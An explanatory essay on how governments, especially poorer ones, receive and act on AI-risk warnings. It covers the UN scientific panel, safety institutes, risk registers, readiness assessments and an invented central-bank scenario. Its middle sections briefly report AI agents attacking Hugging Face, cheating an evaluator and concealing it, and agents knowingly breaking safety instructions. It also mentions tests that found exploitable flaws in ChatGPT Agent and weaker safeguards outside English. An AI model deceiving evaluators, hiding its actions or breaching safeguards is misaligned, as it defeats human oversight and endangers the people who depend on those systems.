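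Explaining a result is a separate job from producing it. At a meeting in New Delhi in February, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI safety with flying the Airbus A380, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Large aircraft leave turbulence behind them, so researchers had to test safe distances under different conditions before anyone could set the rules. Air traffic controllers can use the resulting distances without reading the research. AI has very few such numbers, so an official who reads that AI agents can hide what they do still doesn't know whether to cancel a contract.

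The explanation then has to reach the right official. According to The National, the UN panel's July report went to all 193 member states. UN documents usually reach a country through its diplomats in New York, and one of them has to notice that a paragraph on hacking matters to the central bank.

A warning can reach a minister too late to have much immediate effect. If it arrives a month after the health ministry has signed a five-year contract for an AI system, the ministry may have to wait almost five years to change the terms.

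Governments get warnings through several channels, which differ mainly in who receives them:

| Channel | Usual recipient | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific reports | Diplomats, national leaders | Agreed findings without instructions |
| AI safety institutes | Their own government, AI developers | Test results, some of them public |
| National risk registers | Emergency planners | A scenario, an owner and a plan |
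| Readiness assessments | The ICT or digital ministry | A list of gaps in skills, laws and infrastructure |
| Science advisers and parliamentary technology offices | Ministers, legislators | Short briefings and answers to questions |
| Training and secondments | Individual officials | Skills and contacts |
| The UN-backed capacity network | Mostly universities and research centres | Courses, exchanges, some shared computing |

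### What the UN panel publishes

The General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025, and its 40 members took up their posts the following February. By 1 July they had written a preliminary report on subjects ranging from farming to loss of control over AI. The journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel, said the report included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This standard makes the report hard to dismiss, but it also tends to exclude dangers that specialists are still arguing about, and a government may need to hear about some of those early.

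The panel can publish shorter briefs between its annual reports. The first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, appeared on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which is quick for the UN. The panel drew on both companies' accounts and an investigation by METR, and found that the agents had also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

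The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), draws the immediate lesson that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious lesson is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly break safety instructions.

A ministry can act on the first lesson this week by checking its passwords and backups. It can't change how OpenAI trains its agents, so on the second it can only plan for safeguards to fail and join other governments in asking for better ones. The panel doesn't spell this out, because its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. The September brief describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems, and presents their methods as options. This restraint probably helps keep 193 governments willing to accept the panel's work, but a ministry without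 specialists may have nobody who can choose among the options.

The panel's second brief, in November, was about building AI capacity. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that countries can use existing AI systems, adapt open models or build their own, and should choose according to the problem they want to solve. The panel thought investment in data would have the most reuse value, although data currently gets the least. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, adds that countries can use test questions developed by native speakers to check how a system performs in their own languages.

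Some of these checks need no AI expertise. The panel's July report describes machine translation for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". Any nurse who speaks both languages could catch that error.

The panel's language coverage is limited too. When it first released its *Preliminary Report*, the full text was available only in English and French, and the summary in the UN's six official languages. Portuguese is not one of the six, so an official in Mozambique who works in Portuguese had to read even the summary in a foreign language.

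Ugandan officials can reach the panel more easily because one of its 40 members, Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, works at Makerere University in Kampala. She has promised not to take instructions from any government on panel business, but officials could still ask her what a finding means.

### Two reports with the same chair

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out five months before the UN panel's report. It is part of a series commissioned by the governments that met at Bletchley. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. It covers only general-purpose AI, so an official who wants to understand loss of control or AI-assisted hacking will find more in it than in the UN panel's report. The UN panel covers more subjects and answers to more governments.

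Yoshua Bengio chairs the first report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites that report on the evidence dilemma, among other points. Officials who find the same warning in both documents should therefore not count it as two independent opinions. But other experts worked on each document and could have objected, so the agreement is still some evidence that the warning is sound.

Neither group reports to anyone who has to respond. The panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which, according to the United Nations, does not regulate or enforce. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, requires its members to review their controls on ozone-damaging chemicals at least every four years, using the latest scientific assessment. Findings about ozone therefore go to a meeting that can change binding rules.

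The Dialogue may become somewhat more useful. Its first co-chairs produced an 18-page summary in September, and their successors are expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and will have the panel's next annual report by then.

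No known rule, purchase or plan can yet be confidently credited to the panel. The nearest candidate is the Call for Control, which Finland and Norway launched on the same day as the September brief. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres welcomed both in one statement. But the signatories must have agreed on the text before that day. They may have known what the panel would publish, or both groups may have been reacting to the same attack.

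### Science and politics in the panel's work

Bradley McNeil, who studies the UN's approach to AI, doubts that the panel can be as non-political as its mandate requires. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that how a country should attract investment or govern AI is a political question. The panel warns that a few companies control AI, but it also wants AI to spread quickly, which requires those companies' money and equipment. A local firm could build a national data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. McNeil thinks the panel treats being left out of the AI economy as the problem and recommends nothing that would redistribute control over it.

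The way the UN organises this work gives some grounds for suspicion. Its technology envoy coordinates the panel's secretariat, and his office also supports a network of AI training centres. The panel's July report says that a fund the secretary-general has proposed "may help".

The panel also has safeguards. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content, and the donors it lists are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, with no AI company among them. McNeil's complaint that the panel recommends no redistribution is partly about its mandate, which doesn't allow it to prescribe policy.

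The panel's answers can be correct even when its questions were chosen politically. Anyone can check, for example, where the world's largest AI supercomputers are. The choice of questions matters more for what the panel leaves out, such as military AI, which the General Assembly had excluded. If McNeil is right that the UN rarely asks whether a country should adopt AI at all, officials have to ask that themselves before each purchase.

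### Borrowing another country's tests

AI safety institutes sometimes protect people in countries they have never dealt with. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the US government's testing centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with other techniques could have taken control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The fix also protected users in countries such as Uganda, whose governments had not been involved.

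That is good evidence that a test can change a decision, though a company made that decision. In government, Burnham set up a cabinet committee, but the AI Security Institute's letter was only one of his reasons.

The international network of institutes has also tested models jointly. In an exercise reported in June 2025, Kenya and other members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. Kenya could contribute Swahili speakers even though it has no frontier developer, and Tanzania could use the results without having taken part. The results apply only to those two models, and newer ones may behave differently.

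A ministry that relies on a foreign institute has to accept that institute's priorities. British evaluators, for example, study the risks that worry the British government. Their agreements with companies may keep some findings private, and they have no general duty to warn a government such as Uganda's.

Regional bodies could fill part of this gap. Malaysia set up a safety network for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) when it chaired the group in 2025. The Malaysian minister Gobind Singh Deo told the New Delhi meeting that such arrangements must outlast the governments that create them and have real enforcement powers. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors. A ministry without an evaluator would have nobody to use these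 processors, though they would help a university that already has researchers.

Guterres's proposed framework might help such a ministry more, by making foreign test results easier to compare. The UN's technology envoy says the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety arrangements (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

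Officials can also read developers' own reports on how they manage risk. According to the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, 25 organisations in nine countries had published such reports by February under a voluntary code that came out of the G7's Hiroshima process. Because the companies wrote them, the reports are more useful for finding questions to ask than for reassurance.

### An entry in the risk register

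Emergency planners use a national risk register to turn warnings into preparations. In its 2023 register, Britain scored 89 risks by likelihood and impact, but listed AI separately as a "chronic" risk, without a score.

That was reasonable, because planners can rehearse for a specific event but not for "AI" in general. For example, they can rehearse for a three-day failure of payments between banks after an attack by AI agents, and ask how shops would sell food on the second day. A ministry that wants AI risk in its register should therefore propose two or three such events.

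Governments tend to add risks to their registers after a disaster. Britain's public risk register did not include volcanic ash in early 2010. That April, ash from an eruption in Iceland closed British airspace for most of a week, and the government added the risk to the next edition.

In a poor country, the risk register may be the most practical channel. The office that plans for floods and epidemics often has more staff than the digital ministry, and its staff know how to run an exercise. They don't need to understand how an AI agent breaks into a system, as long as someone can describe what would stop working and for how long. But adding a risk to the register changes very little if nobody rehearses the response, and the register can't help with a catastrophe that leaves no functioning government to respond.

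### Readiness assessments

In its readiness assessment, UNESCO asks governments about their countries' laws, society and culture, economy, education and research, and technology. The International Monetary Fund ranks countries' preparedness for AI, using measures of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Critics complain that such tools measure the adoption of AI more than its dangers.

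The UN panel also criticises standard frameworks for counting investments, training programmes and institutions without measuring whether people have gained useful abilities. A government could raise its score by opening a data centre, even if an attacker soon shut it down.

UNESCO can fairly reply that its assessment covers privacy, discrimination and legal protection as well as computers, because it is based on an international recommendation about the ethics of AI. Skills and institutions also help a country respond when something goes wrong. The criticism is stronger for harms from abroad, which Uganda's assessment with the ITU left out.

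Readiness assessments have an advantage over the UN panel's reports because a ministry has usually agreed to take part and expects the result. UNESCO says Chile followed its recommendations when it updated its national AI policy and introduced an AI bill in 2024. This is UNESCO's own account, and Chile is a high-income country that already had an AI policy. Even so, few other channels have been linked to both a national policy and a draft law.

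Assessors could correct much of the bias towards adoption by adding a few questions. They could ask which essential services would stop if a foreign supplier withdrew its AI model, and who has the authority to disconnect a hospital system at night. A ministry could answer both without knowing how the model works.

### Advisers, courses and secondments

The response to the volcanic ash also shows what a good science adviser does. Pilots had followed a rule to avoid all ash. British scientists, engine makers and the aviation regulator worked out how much ash an engine could tolerate, and the regulator used this to set a limit that let most flights resume. This work depended on the engine makers' data, just as an adviser on AI would need data from AI developers.

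Science advisers serve ministers, and parliamentary technology offices do similar work for legislators. Britain's office, which opened in 1989, writes short briefings that outside experts review before publication. A parliament that can't afford such an office could ask a university scientist to review one briefing a month. It would be hard to trace a law back to a briefing, but a legislator who has read one depends less on lobbyists for information.

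Between 2013 and 2017, Britain spent about £16 million helping officials in 12 African and Asian countries use research. Evaluators found that training alone rarely changed how the officials worked. It had more effect when trainers stayed to help with real tasks and senior officials supported the change.

A randomised trial with deputy ministers in Pakistan was more encouraging. Daniel Chen, Sultan Mehmood and Shaheen Naseer found that teaching them to judge evidence about cause and effect made them willing to pay more for such evidence and more likely to choose a policy it supported. Neither study dealt with AI, but they suggest that a course on AI risk should have each official work on something from their own job, such as a contract due for renewal.

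The UN panel suggests lending technical staff to regulators. For a ministry of six people, hosting a specialist for six months is much better than sending away one of its own staff, which would leave five people to do the work. The specialist should spend part of the time writing instructions that the permanent staff can follow afterwards.

It matters who pays the specialist. At the New Delhi meeting, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank wanted to connect developing countries with technology companies whose "red teams" attack their own systems to find weaknesses. These companies know their products best, and a ministry should not dismiss a warning because it came from one of them. But a company that helps write the ministry's security requirements may write them so that only its own product qualifies. The ministry can accept the technical help and ask someone else, perhaps the regional response team,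 to check the requirements before it buys anything.

### Twenty-seven centres and a proposed fund

A UN-backed network for building AI capacity started in Geneva on 5 July 2026. Institutions from China, Senegal and India led the preparations, and its members came from 19 countries and organisations, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). By late November the network had 27 centres in five regions, WAM reported. The centres plan to offer courses, exchanges, and wider access to open data and computing power.

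Most of this will reach universities before it reaches ministries. Tanzania's only member of the network is a science and technology institute in Arusha. In The Citizen's *Tanzania enters Global AI network to drive digital transformation*, its vice-chancellor described university training, summer schools, competitions, exchanges and joint approaches to evaluating AI systems. The joint evaluation would be most useful to a government trying to judge a product, but Tanzanian officials would have to bring the institute a system to evaluate. The network is five months old, so it is too early to expect it to have changed a decision.

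Guterres also wants a global fund for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. In New Delhi he set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026)). On 23 November he still described the fund as a proposal, and the appeal at the end of the Bridgetown summit contained no firm pledges to it, though some governments may have made offers elsewhere. Ministries can't hire staff on the basis of the target alone.

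The African Development Bank and UNDP have another initiative, AI 10 Billion, whose money is separate from the UN fund. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the initiative was moving into implementation in five countries in October.

How the fund is spent may matter more than whether it reaches $3 billion. Paying one AI risk specialist $50,000 a year in each of the 25 or so low-income countries would cost $1.25 million a year, about 0.04 per cent of the target. Spending the whole fund on computing power could leave those countries without a specialist.

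McNeil fears that the fund would deepen poor countries' dependence if technology companies contributed their own models, training and computing power. His concern is reasonable, because a ministry whose staff have learned only one company's system will find it hard to switch to another. But most of these countries already depend on foreign suppliers. If the fund took cash and let countries choose what to buy, including open models, it could reduce that dependence.

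### A central bank receives a warning

In this invented example, a country of 5 million people has nine commercial banks, a central bank and a four-person government ICT unit. A foreign safety institute warns the unit that AI agents can break into a software package that six of the commercial banks use to keep accounts and move money. The institute does not describe the flaws, because that would help attackers.

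Nobody in the country can test the claim. But the governor of the central bank has legal power over the banks, and by Tuesday her staff and the ICT unit have sent the supplier five questions:

| Question | A useful answer | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which versions does the warning affect? | A list of versions | "Our software is secure" |
| When will you fix them, and who installs the fix? | A date and a named engineer | "In a future release" |
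| Who outside your company has checked the fix? | A report the central bank can read | Nobody |
| Which AI agents can enter our banks' systems, and what can they do there? | A list of agents and permissions | The supplier doesn't know |
| If another customer has a break-in, how soon will you tell us? | Within a day, in writing | The supplier cannot discuss other customers |

The supplier could lie or be wrong. The central bank can ask a foreign regulator whose banks use the package the same questions, then compare the answers. It can also write the supplier's answers into the next contract, so that a false answer has legal consequences.

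Since January 2025, EU law has required contracts between financial firms and their technology suppliers to cover matters such as help during an incident and what happens when the customer leaves. The governor's lawyers can copy the relevant clauses and add a right to cancel an AI agent's passwords immediately. Two of the six banks renew their contracts next year. For the other four, she may have to impose the terms through the conditions of their banking licences.

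She also needs a rule for when to disconnect the payment system, because disconnecting it is expensive. Suppose half a day without payments costs the country $1.5 million and a successful attack would cost $20 million. If disconnecting would prevent the whole loss, it is worth doing when the chance of an attack is above 7.5 per cent. If it would prevent only half the loss, the threshold is 15 per cent. Nobody will know the chance exactly, but if she has the threshold in advance, she can decide in minutes whether the signs are serious enough to disconnect.

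That official has to be on duty at weekends. In February 2016, thieves stole $81 million by sending false payment orders in the name of Bangladesh's central bank. They timed the theft for a weekend, when the people who might have stopped it were harder to reach.

The next step is to rehearse the response to a payments failure. If rehearsing costs $60,000 a year and would shorten a failure from four days to two, and each day costs $3 million, it would save $6 million per failure. It is then worth paying for if the yearly chance of such a failure is above 1 per cent, whether the cause is an AI agent, a criminal or a flood.

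The governor then orders all nine banks to report suspicious activity within 24 hours, and the ICT unit joins a regional response team. One bank that sees an odd login may ignore it, but if two banks in each of five countries report the same login, the regional team has ten cases and good reason to warn everyone. The UN panel said in its September brief that, for AI failures generally, no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

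After taking these steps, the central bank still won't know whether the supplier's fix works, or whether the next AI model will get round it. The ICT unit can't find flaws nobody has reported or examine a model its developer hasn't released. The governor has no power to stop the agents if they are running on computers abroad. Her preparations would also do very little against AI systems that had escaped human control altogether.

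She can't verify the original warning either. She acted on it because the institute had a good reputation and the first steps were cheap. If institutes, suppliers and consultants start sending warnings every week, the unit's four people won't be able to follow them all up, and they will need someone they trust outside the country to say which ones can wait.
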